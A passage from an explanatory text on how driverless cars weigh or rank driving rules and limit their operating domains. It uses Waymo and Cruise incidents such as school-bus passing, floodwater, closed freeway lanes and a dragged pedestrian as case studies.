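Giving the system the missing fact, as in the earlier test, has mixed results here. If the true chance that the car is in the way is 0.1 and somebody corrects the forecast, the car stays, so the right action was unclear and the fact settled it. But if the car is in the way, the chance is 1 and staying carries a penalty of 30. Under the formula, the car then drives past a bus that is letting children off, even though the forecast is perfect. That part of the fault is in the goal as written, and the designer can correct it only by changing the relative weight of the two requirements.

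Adding up all the driving objectives in this way, with a weight on each, is the most common design for cars trained by reinforcement learning, according to Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving*. Engineers usually set the weights by trial and error or infer them from human driving. Jin and colleagues warn that a car trained on such a sum may concentrate on one objective and neglect others, driving too aggressively to gain speed or too timidly to stay safe.

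A designer could try to repair the school bus formula by setting the penalty for going at 200 instead of 20. A car that was certain to be in the way would then stay, because the penalty for staying is only 30. But if the formula adds 30 for each vehicle that the car holds up, a queue of seven brings the penalty for staying to 210, and the car goes.

### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* prevents this by ranking the requirements instead of adding them up. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) for the driverless cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. Each rule is a function r that measures how badly a course of events x breaks it, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the energy transferred to people's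 bodies. A car that can't avoid breaking a rule will break it as little as possible.

The designer ranks some rules above others, and can also tie two rules or leave them unranked. The result is a partial order that allows ties, which mathematicians call a *preorder*. To compare two candidate paths, the planner applies this definition:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

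A path that breaks one rule more than another path does can still be the better choice, but only if it breaks a more important rule less. Suppose "stay for the school bus" ranks above "do not impede". Staying breaks the impeding rule more than going does, but it breaks the bus rule less, so staying is the better choice. That is true whether the forecast is 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and however many vehicles are waiting.

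Censi and colleagues also give an example in which the ranking leaves a choice open. A car finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

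The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule about length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither above the other. Path a is the worst because it alone breaks the top rule, and c beats d because it is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't determine whether b or c is better, since each breaks a middle rule that the other obeys. The best path is b if the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c if the ranking is reversed. A weighted sum would always produce an answer here, even if nobody had considered whether lane keeping or clearance matters more.

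Rulebooks still allow weighted sums among tied rules. When each rule is either satisfied or broken, a weighted sum can also reproduce a strict ranking exactly. If four ranked rules have penalties of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking the top rule adds a penalty of 8, while breaking the other three together adds only 7. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies this principle to a planner's reward, giving more weight to satisfying each rule than to satisfying all the lower ones together.

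The guarantee disappears when breaches are a matter of degree and have no upper limit. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) accept this so that their planner can run faster. The planner sorts driving rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalises breaches in each tier far more heavily than breaches in the next. It doesn't have to solve a separate problem for each tier, which makes it easier to produce a new plan ten times a second. They acknowledge that a big enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's average compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules was almost the same as that of the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with the speed limit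 was 2.3 percentage points lower.

### When a ranking is too strict

A strict ranking of rules ignores how much is at stake in the lower-ranked ones. Censi and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating two vehicles that appeared 12 metres ahead of a test car and moved towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car's planner swerved into the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to brake and so made the impact slower. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would be somebody else's, the planner stayed in its lane and accepted the faster impact. Censi and colleagues present this as the intended result, but a passenger might well prefer the slower impact.

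The school bus ranking can also forbid a sensible exception. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, no children are near the road, and the car can let the ambulance through only by pulling forward past the bus. If staying stopped for the bus ranks above not impeding anyone, the car will block the ambulance until the bus's lights stop flashing.

The designer could write finer rules and rank them, with "do not endanger a person" at the top, followed by "do not block an ambulance on a call", "stay for the school bus" and "do not block any other vehicle". The car would then pull forward for the ambulance but not for a city bus. This works if the car can recognise an ambulance reliably. If it mistakes another noise for a siren, it may drive past the school bus again, so each exception adds another way for a wrong forecast to change what the car does.

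Rulebooks originally compared completed sequences of events, but a planner has to choose before it knows what pedestrians will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, so lower-ranked rules can decide between paths that are all safe enough.

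In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of people on the pavement. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and passenger comfort, neither of which ranks above the other.

| What the car does | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Average collision score | Worst collision score | Lower rules broken |
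|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slows gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keeps its speed but moves over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. As with the robot in the cafeteria, the surroundings depend partly on what the taxi does.

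If the designer tolerates no risk of a collision, the car brakes to a stop, or moves over if being a metre out of lane is acceptable. A car with this rulebook and no thresholds would stop whenever it came up to people on a pavement, much like the frozen robot. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. Slowing gently is best if, for example, the designer looks only at the worst case and accepts a score of 175 but not 225. The ranking is the same throughout, but the best action depends on the thresholds, so the designer now has to choose tolerances instead of weights. A regulator can at least debate a tolerance, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, more easily than a weight of 30.

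Thresholds also make planning harder to compute. A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), gives a search method that works down the ranking and discards policies that cannot be best. The search can stop at any time and report a limit on how far its answer is from the optimum, provided the designer knows how quickly each risk can change between similar policies.

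### Choosing the order

Someone has to rank the rules before they conflict on the road. In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, which make 105 pairs to compare. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including ones as minor as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. Sorting the rules into a dozen ranked groups reduces the comparisons between groups to 66. Adding a new rule anywhere but at the bottom can change comparisons that were already settled. Censi and colleagues want public regulation, not engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

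A wrong ranking of two rules can go unnoticed if they seldom conflict. This may be what happened at Waymo, where the feature against impeding caused no known trouble with school buses until the forecasts changed. Misplaced priorities also played a part in the company's 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires designers to rank every pair of rules or treat them as equal. This guarantees an answer whenever two rules conflict, but it also makes designers decide conflicts they have never seen.

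The order of priority could instead come from people's judgements of actual driving. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorted 19 driving rules into seven groups and tested a ranking of five of them on 92 traffic scenes. People had compared pairs of paths in these scenes, and one fixed ranking agreed with their preference about 81% of the time. This is a good result, since a typical individual agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time. However, the test left out progress and passenger comfort, so it provides little evidence about conflicts between safety and progress.

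Chang and colleagues then let the ranking vary from scene to scene, always keeping the most safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 86%. They chose each ranking to fit the same judgements they scored it on, so 86% is the upper limit for reordering these groups and doesn't predict agreement on new scenes. In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the fixed ranking, swerving to give them more room was the better choice, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A designer would have had trouble anticipating that preference.

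Other researchers train the car on exceptions directly. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) puts a rulebook into the reward and trains the car in normal traffic first, then in unusual scenes where it has to learn when to break a rule. This approach depends on the training including the right unusual scenes.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods, describes an experimental system that looks up the traffic law for the current scene and uses a language model to interpret it. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model recommends stopping. Waymo's cars already slowed or stopped for the bus, so this advice would have helped them only if it also took priority over the instruction not to impede traffic.

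### After the fix

NHTSA had begun investigating in October 2025, before the recall, because of an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA asked the company what criteria allowed the car or Waymo's remote staff to decide to pass a stopped bus.

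Most of the known violations happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district had documented 19 by early December, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Officials there told The Washington Times (2025) that at least three happened after Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. By January the district had counted 20, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and two more incidents followed that month.

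In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the violations, but it may still have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 21 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about four-fifths.

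Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is weak evidence of improvement, because schools close for the summer and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

At least one of them seems to have had a different cause from the problem behind the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to *remote assistance*, people who answer a car's questions from a distance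 without steering it. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Ranking the bus rule first doesn't help if the car has the wrong information about the bus. Once the car accepted the answer, it treated the rule as no longer applying, so driving on was the correct action under the ranking. The junction car made a similar error when it classified a police officer as an ordinary pedestrian, but in Austin the wrong information came from a person.

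The car could instead treat the assistant's answer as evidence. Suppose its cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 16%. If the car may proceed only when that chance is below 1%, it would keep waiting.

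## Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes: limiting where the system may drive

A company that cannot trust its driverless cars to act correctly in some situation can try to keep them out of it. The company sets an *operating domain* (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo narrowed its cars' domain several times in 2026, after one car drove into floodwater and others into closed freeway lanes.

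### Setting the limits

An operating domain is a list of environmental parameters with an allowed range for each. A simple one might allow mapped streets inside a city boundary with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at any hour, in light rain but not in snow or thick fog. The usual definition, from the engineering society SAE International, also covers features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent, such as a central barrier. Anything the list leaves out, like a fallen tree or a street party, can still turn up inside the domain, and the car's policy has to handle it.

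A company applying to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the domain its cars will drive in and certifies that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The DMV issues separate permits for driverless testing and public deployment. The state's utilities commission decides where driverless taxis may carry passengers. In August 2026 it let Waymo serve more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and open in Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. NHTSA mostly acts later, through investigations and recalls. Waymo's own safety committees set tighter limits than the regulators do, sometimes within a day.

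A computer can enforce some limits before a trip starts by comparing the route with a map, the clock and the weather forecast, and refusing any ride that would take the car outside its domain. Rain or fog can also start during the trip, so the car needs to measure them with its sensors or receive warnings from the company's staff. If the car is about to leave its domain, it takes another route or uses its *fallback*, a default action such as pulling over.

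The car has to detect the limit of its domain early enough to stop. At 65 miles per hour, a car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop, compared with 21 metres at 25 miles per hour. Deep water and closed lanes are particularly difficult because the car has to recognise them with the same software that it uses for driving. If that software misreads the scene, the car can leave its domain without detecting it.

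Being inside the domain means only that the company accepted the conditions. Federal crash reports for driverless cars include a yes-or-no entry for whether the car was inside its domain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces one where the entry is "yes" for a Waymo car that had a collision while turning left in a car park under a cloudy sky. Nobody reported an injury.

### Shrinking the world to fit the policy

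Restricting where the system may drive reduces the number of combinations engineers must consider. Twenty yes-or-no parameters give the 1,048,576 combinations counted earlier. A company that excludes snow, thick fog, heavy rain, unpaved roads and freeways fixes five parameters at "no", which leaves 32,768. Each further exclusion halves the number again and removes every interaction that involves the excluded parameter. If the car never drives on ice, for example, engineers don't have to work out how ice changes the danger of a hidden side road.

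Restricting where the car may drive also makes worst-case planning less conservative, because it shrinks the uncertainty set. If the company keeps its cars off icy roads, the planner can safely ignore ice. Deleting difficult states from the set without restricting the car would be unsafe, because the car would still meet them on the road.

A company can apply a restriction before it understands what went wrong. Waymo's engineers had to find the cause of the school bus violations before they could correct it. When a company restricts where its cars drive, it mainly loses rides, which it can count, while much of the harm from a failed policy falls on people outside the car. The company can start on the easiest roads, gather evidence there, and add conditions one at a time. If it adds each condition only after the policy has passed a demanding test in it, the company never has to rely on the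 policy in untested conditions.

### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, describes the event and covers 3,791 vehicles. The defect is that on faster roads a car may slow down for such water without stopping, and it can lose control if it drives in.

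Waymo left the space for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is that stopping is more dangerous on a fast road than on a quiet street. Suppose the software estimates a 3% chance that the water is impassable, and the penalty for driving into impassable water is 1,000. The expected penalty for driving on is then 30. On a quiet street, the penalty for stopping might be 5, so the car stops. On a fast road, it might be 60 because the vehicle behind could hit the car, so the car drives on.

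If those numbers were right, driving on would be the better choice given the information the car had, even when it ended badly. Waymo called the behaviour a defect, so it presumably judged that its software underestimated either the chance of deep water or the harm it does.

A car that slows down and then drives into floodwater may learn how deep the water is only once it is in it. Slowing down is a compromise between stopping and driving on, but it doesn't offer the protection of the saucer in Savage's omelet example, which let the cook inspect the egg safely.

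A rule to stop at all suspicious water would be simple to write, but it could make the car stop needlessly on fast roads. If one in a hundred patches the software flags is impassable, 99 of every 100 stops will be needless. A better remedy would have to improve the car's judgement of depth or get the car off the road before it reaches the water.

On the day of the incident, Waymo instead restricted the domain, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car was likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The company called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing description of the final remedy.

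Suppose, for illustration, that heavy rain is forecast for 2% of the hours in a year, and that 90% of a fleet's encounters with flooded roads happen in those hours. A company that keeps its cars off fast roads at those times gives up very little service and avoids most of the danger. The other 10% of encounters come from burst water mains, blocked drains and storms that nobody forecast. The restriction doesn't prevent those, and a car with unchanged software may slow down and drive into the water again.

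### Cones on the freeway

On the day of the flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee also began to review a series of mistakes on freeways in Phoenix, Arizona. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April had driven past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to them and entered freeway lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

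We can tell these faults apart by asking whether giving the car a missing fact would correct its behaviour. A car that has not recognised a closed ramp will probably stay out if somebody tells it the ramp is closed. The measures after the Phoenix events, which included better awareness of closures, were partly an attempt to do that. But if the car has recognised the construction zone and ranks it below some other hazard, telling it about the zone again changes nothing. Its designers have to change the ranking, as they did for the school bus. Waymo joined the two faults with "and/or" and did not say how many of the seven cars had each one.

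The flood case is mostly a ranking failure, since the car had detected the water. It is a less clear example because "possibly impassable" leaves out the water's depth, the information the car needed most.

A planner may also be especially likely to choose a closed lane. Normally, an empty lane is a good place to go when a lorry brakes ahead or another car cuts in, because there is nothing in it to hit. A lane closed by cones is often the emptiest on the road. If the software scores collision risk mainly from the objects it can detect, it will rate the closed lane safest until workers or machines come into range. At freeway speed, the car may then have too little distance left to stop.

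Fixing only one fault has a limited benefit. Suppose the software recognises 90% of closures and ranks 90% of those correctly. The car then stays out of 81% of closures. Raising recognition alone to 99% brings that figure to 89%. Raising both rates to 99% brings it to 98%, but a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a month would still enter about 20 of them.

In its original notice to NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. It had begun installing the software the day before. The amended notice of 2 July describes improvements to both recognition and ranking. The new software also slows the car if it may already be in a construction zone, which is a sensible precaution because it limits the harm even when the software recognizes the zone late. It helps the car respond better to emergency vehicles there, too. Waymo added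 measures to identify planned zones in advance and to let remote assistants do more for a car that enters one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June.

### The autumn recurrence

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three days later, three cars entered coned-off construction lanes on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

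A day later, a Waymo car encountered a *traffic break*, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash further along. The car tried to overtake and drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

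On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways under both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones. He noted that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

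The DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and thinks each recall covers the entire driverless fleet.

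| Entries into closed freeway zones or lanes, 2026 | Cars or incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved how cars learned of closures |
| Bay Area, 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving, installed new software from 16 June, resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Changed the software on 6 November |
| Near Burlingame, 9 November | 3 | Paused freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall |

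The June software did not solve the problem, though it may have made entries rarer. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars met in each period, because Waymo was growing throughout. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, the only ones then capable of driverless freeway driving, while the November recall also included the sixth generation. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in late October, while the new incidents were occurring, Waymo was adding that area to its service within a week.

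### Fixing one case at a time

Waymo's repairs corresponded fairly closely to the incidents. After cars missed signs on closed ramps, Waymo improved their information about closures. After cars drove between cones, it improved recognition and changed the priorities. Then a traffic break closed the road with a moving police car instead of signs or cones.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, defends this way of learning. He argues that driving is social and depends on gestures and improvised arrangements that the written rules don't cover. He expects companies to solve such cases as they come up, as human drivers do. A fleet has one large advantage over human drivers, because a single software update can give every car the lesson from one car's mistake.

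But Hogan's own account of his first traffic break counts against his argument. He had never heard of the practice and found it confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably didn't want to be passed. He handled the new case well enough without an earlier failure with traffic breaks, because he already had the broader idea that police may take control of a road.

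Teaching the system such a broad idea prevents mistakes that haven't happened yet, while a repair for one arrangement of cones may only prevent the same mistake from happening again. It is hard to judge from outside which kind of repair Waymo's June software was, because the phrase "improve the recognition of freeway construction zones" could describe either.

The company could get a rough answer from its own records. Under a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is about equal to the share of past cases whose kind has occurred only once. If 12 of the 24 known entries each had a cause that no other entry shared, about half of future entries would probably have new causes, and fixing every known cause would prevent only the other half. If nearly all the entries had the same few causes, case-by-case repair would work much better.

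The number of entries can overstate the number of causes. Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days, including the three at a single closure near Burlingame. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so seven entries in a day may reveal only one or two faults. Likewise, a hundred cars that pass one closure correctly provide little more evidence than one car does.

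### An officer out of sight

The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction, and then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers summarises the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before filing the recall.

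The junction car described earlier misclassified the officer from the start, whereas this car recognised the signal but apparently stopped acting on it. If the policy responds only to the current camera images, it loses an instruction whenever a van blocks the view of the person who gave it. The policy has to use a memory of what the car has observed.

A car should trust an officer's last signal less the longer it goes without seeing the officer. Suppose the officer changes signals every 30 seconds on average, at unpredictable moments, and a van blocks the car's view for three seconds. There is about a 10% chance that the signal changed while the view was blocked. In the junction example with the ambulance behind, going had an expected penalty of 500 if the officer's stop signal was in force and 50 if it was not. With a 90% chance that the stop signal is still in force, going has an expected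 penalty of 455, against 200 for waiting, so the car should wait. After a minute without a view of the officer, the old signal is much less reliable, and the car needs to look again or ask for help.

Waymo did not handle this fault by restricting where its cars may drive, and it is hard to see how it could have. In any city, police may direct traffic at any junction after a crash, a power cut or a football match.

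### Hazards inside the boundary

The same objection applies, less strongly, to floodwater and cones, which can appear inside any area that a regulator might approve. A company can exclude closed lanes from the operating domain, but its cars can comply only if they recognise closed lanes, which they could not do. Maps of planned roadworks help with part of the problem, but they don't cover misplaced cones or crews that start early.

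So the company has to exclude a larger set of roads or conditions that it can identify reliably. Waymo stopped driving on all freeways to keep its cars out of the few closed lanes. This rules out many harmless miles, and the cars still have to deal with roadworks on city streets. A weather restriction also rules out harmless driving, since it keeps cars off dry roads when the forecast is wrong.

A taxi kept off the freeway takes city streets instead, where it meets more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, although a crash at city speeds is usually less severe. Whether the restriction makes people safer overall depends on how well Waymo's cars handle the replacement routes and how many passengers switch to a human driver. Protecting road workers may well justify the restriction, but it reduces total risk by less than it reduces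 risk on freeways.

A domain limit can conflict with another instruction. Hogan asks what happens if police direct a car onto a diversion that leads to a highway it may not use. The car must either disobey the officer or leave its domain. A designer could rank obeying the officer above staying in the domain, but then the car would be on a highway that the company had judged too difficult for it.

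Waymo responds that the freeway pause is temporary (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*) and that the closed-lane incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries. A spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the recalls standard steps in refining the technology as the company moves into more complex surroundings.

The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that entering closed lanes is safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven entries in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time. So the eleven autumn incidents rule out only quite large risks, and they rule out less if the three cars near Burlingame count as one test. The DMV based its decision on the presence of workers and equipment in the closures, which is a reasonable way to judge a danger before anyone gets hurt.

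A stronger argument is that the restriction is temporary, since a company is supposed to withdraw its cars, repair the policy and then widen the domain again. Waymo did this after May but had to withdraw again in November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the November withdrawal as the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California in a year. Rivers reports that Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes as of 30 November.

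Before returning its cars to the freeway, Waymo needs to test the repair on closures that the engineers did not use when they wrote it. It could do this with a human driver ready to take over. To be 95% confident that its cars would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 different closures in a row without entering any.

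## A blackout and a dragged pedestrian: when stopping or asking for help fails

Police officers, floodwater and misplaced cones can turn up anywhere in a driverless car's operating domain, so the car also needs a default for when its software can't tell what to do. Driverless taxi companies commonly use two defaults, performing a fallback manoeuvre and asking remote assistance for help.

### Stopping and asking

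A fallback manoeuvre ends in what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The name is somewhat misleading, because some other action might have been safer. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash.

A fallback is attractive in an open environment because the software can use it without diagnosing the problem. The designer can write one response for everything that might confuse the software, and that response works without a phone signal.

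Some fallbacks require more knowledge than others. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, ranked its cars' faults in five levels, according to an investigation report it filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest faults, the car kept working or finished its trip. At the third level, it pulled over at the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places like junctions, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. Pulling over lets other vehicles pass and makes them less likely to hit the car. But the car has to move to pull over, so its software needs to know what is around it.

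A remote assistant can identify things the software has no category for, such as a street party or an unusual hand signal. The car keeps control of its steering and brakes, so a slow connection doesn't make it swerve. One assistant can serve many cars because each needs help only occasionally. The arrangement depends on a working connection, a free assistant and a correct answer. In the Austin school bus incident, the assistant was available but gave the wrong answer.

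### The pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened from the Cruise car's recordings.

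| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins another stop |
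| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by braking no later than the moment she landed, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. According to the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact triggered the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

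That rule made sense for the collisions its designers presumably had in mind. Somebody struck by the side of a car usually ends up beside it, and a stationary car in a lane of traffic can cause a second crash. But this pedestrian was lying in front of the car. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore registered her as being beside the car.

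The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even after a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The goal of limiting harm after a crash was right, but the car acted on wrong information. It would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct. Recognising that it had hit a pedestrian would not have changed its response, because the software already responded to everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian.

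A different fallback ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the wheels turned by different amounts, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### The price of a short wait

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it pulled over. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves, even if it holds up traffic.

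The penalties in the junction example support his view. They were 1 for each second of delay and 100,000 for a collision that was certain to happen. Suppose that dragging somebody counts as a collision, and that an assistant can find out within 30 seconds whether anyone is under the car. Waiting then adds a penalty of at most 30, so it is worthwhile if the chance that somebody is there exceeds 3 in 10,000. After an impact with an object that may well be a person, the chance is surely much higher.

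The remote assistant could still be wrong. Cruise's remote staff saw the crash and classified it as a minor collision. A car that waits for an answer also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes, and after a collision the obvious rule is to stay stopped.

Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced the design. Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in the road and blocked traffic, which drew heavy criticism and gave the company a strong incentive to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He considers this explanation plausible but has no record of the engineers' reasons.

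California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had not told it about the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. Its November recall covered 950 vehicles and changed how the software chooses its response to a collision. Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but that doesn't establish how it would respond to other unusual collisions.

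From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The 100-million-mile figure looks optimistic, because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. The chance of such a collision within that distance was about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles, compared with about 39% at one per 10 million.

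Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city showed the drawbacks of one possible response to this crash, which is to make cars stay put whenever the right action is unclear.

### When the signals went dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At some of them, though, the software requested confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for a reply.

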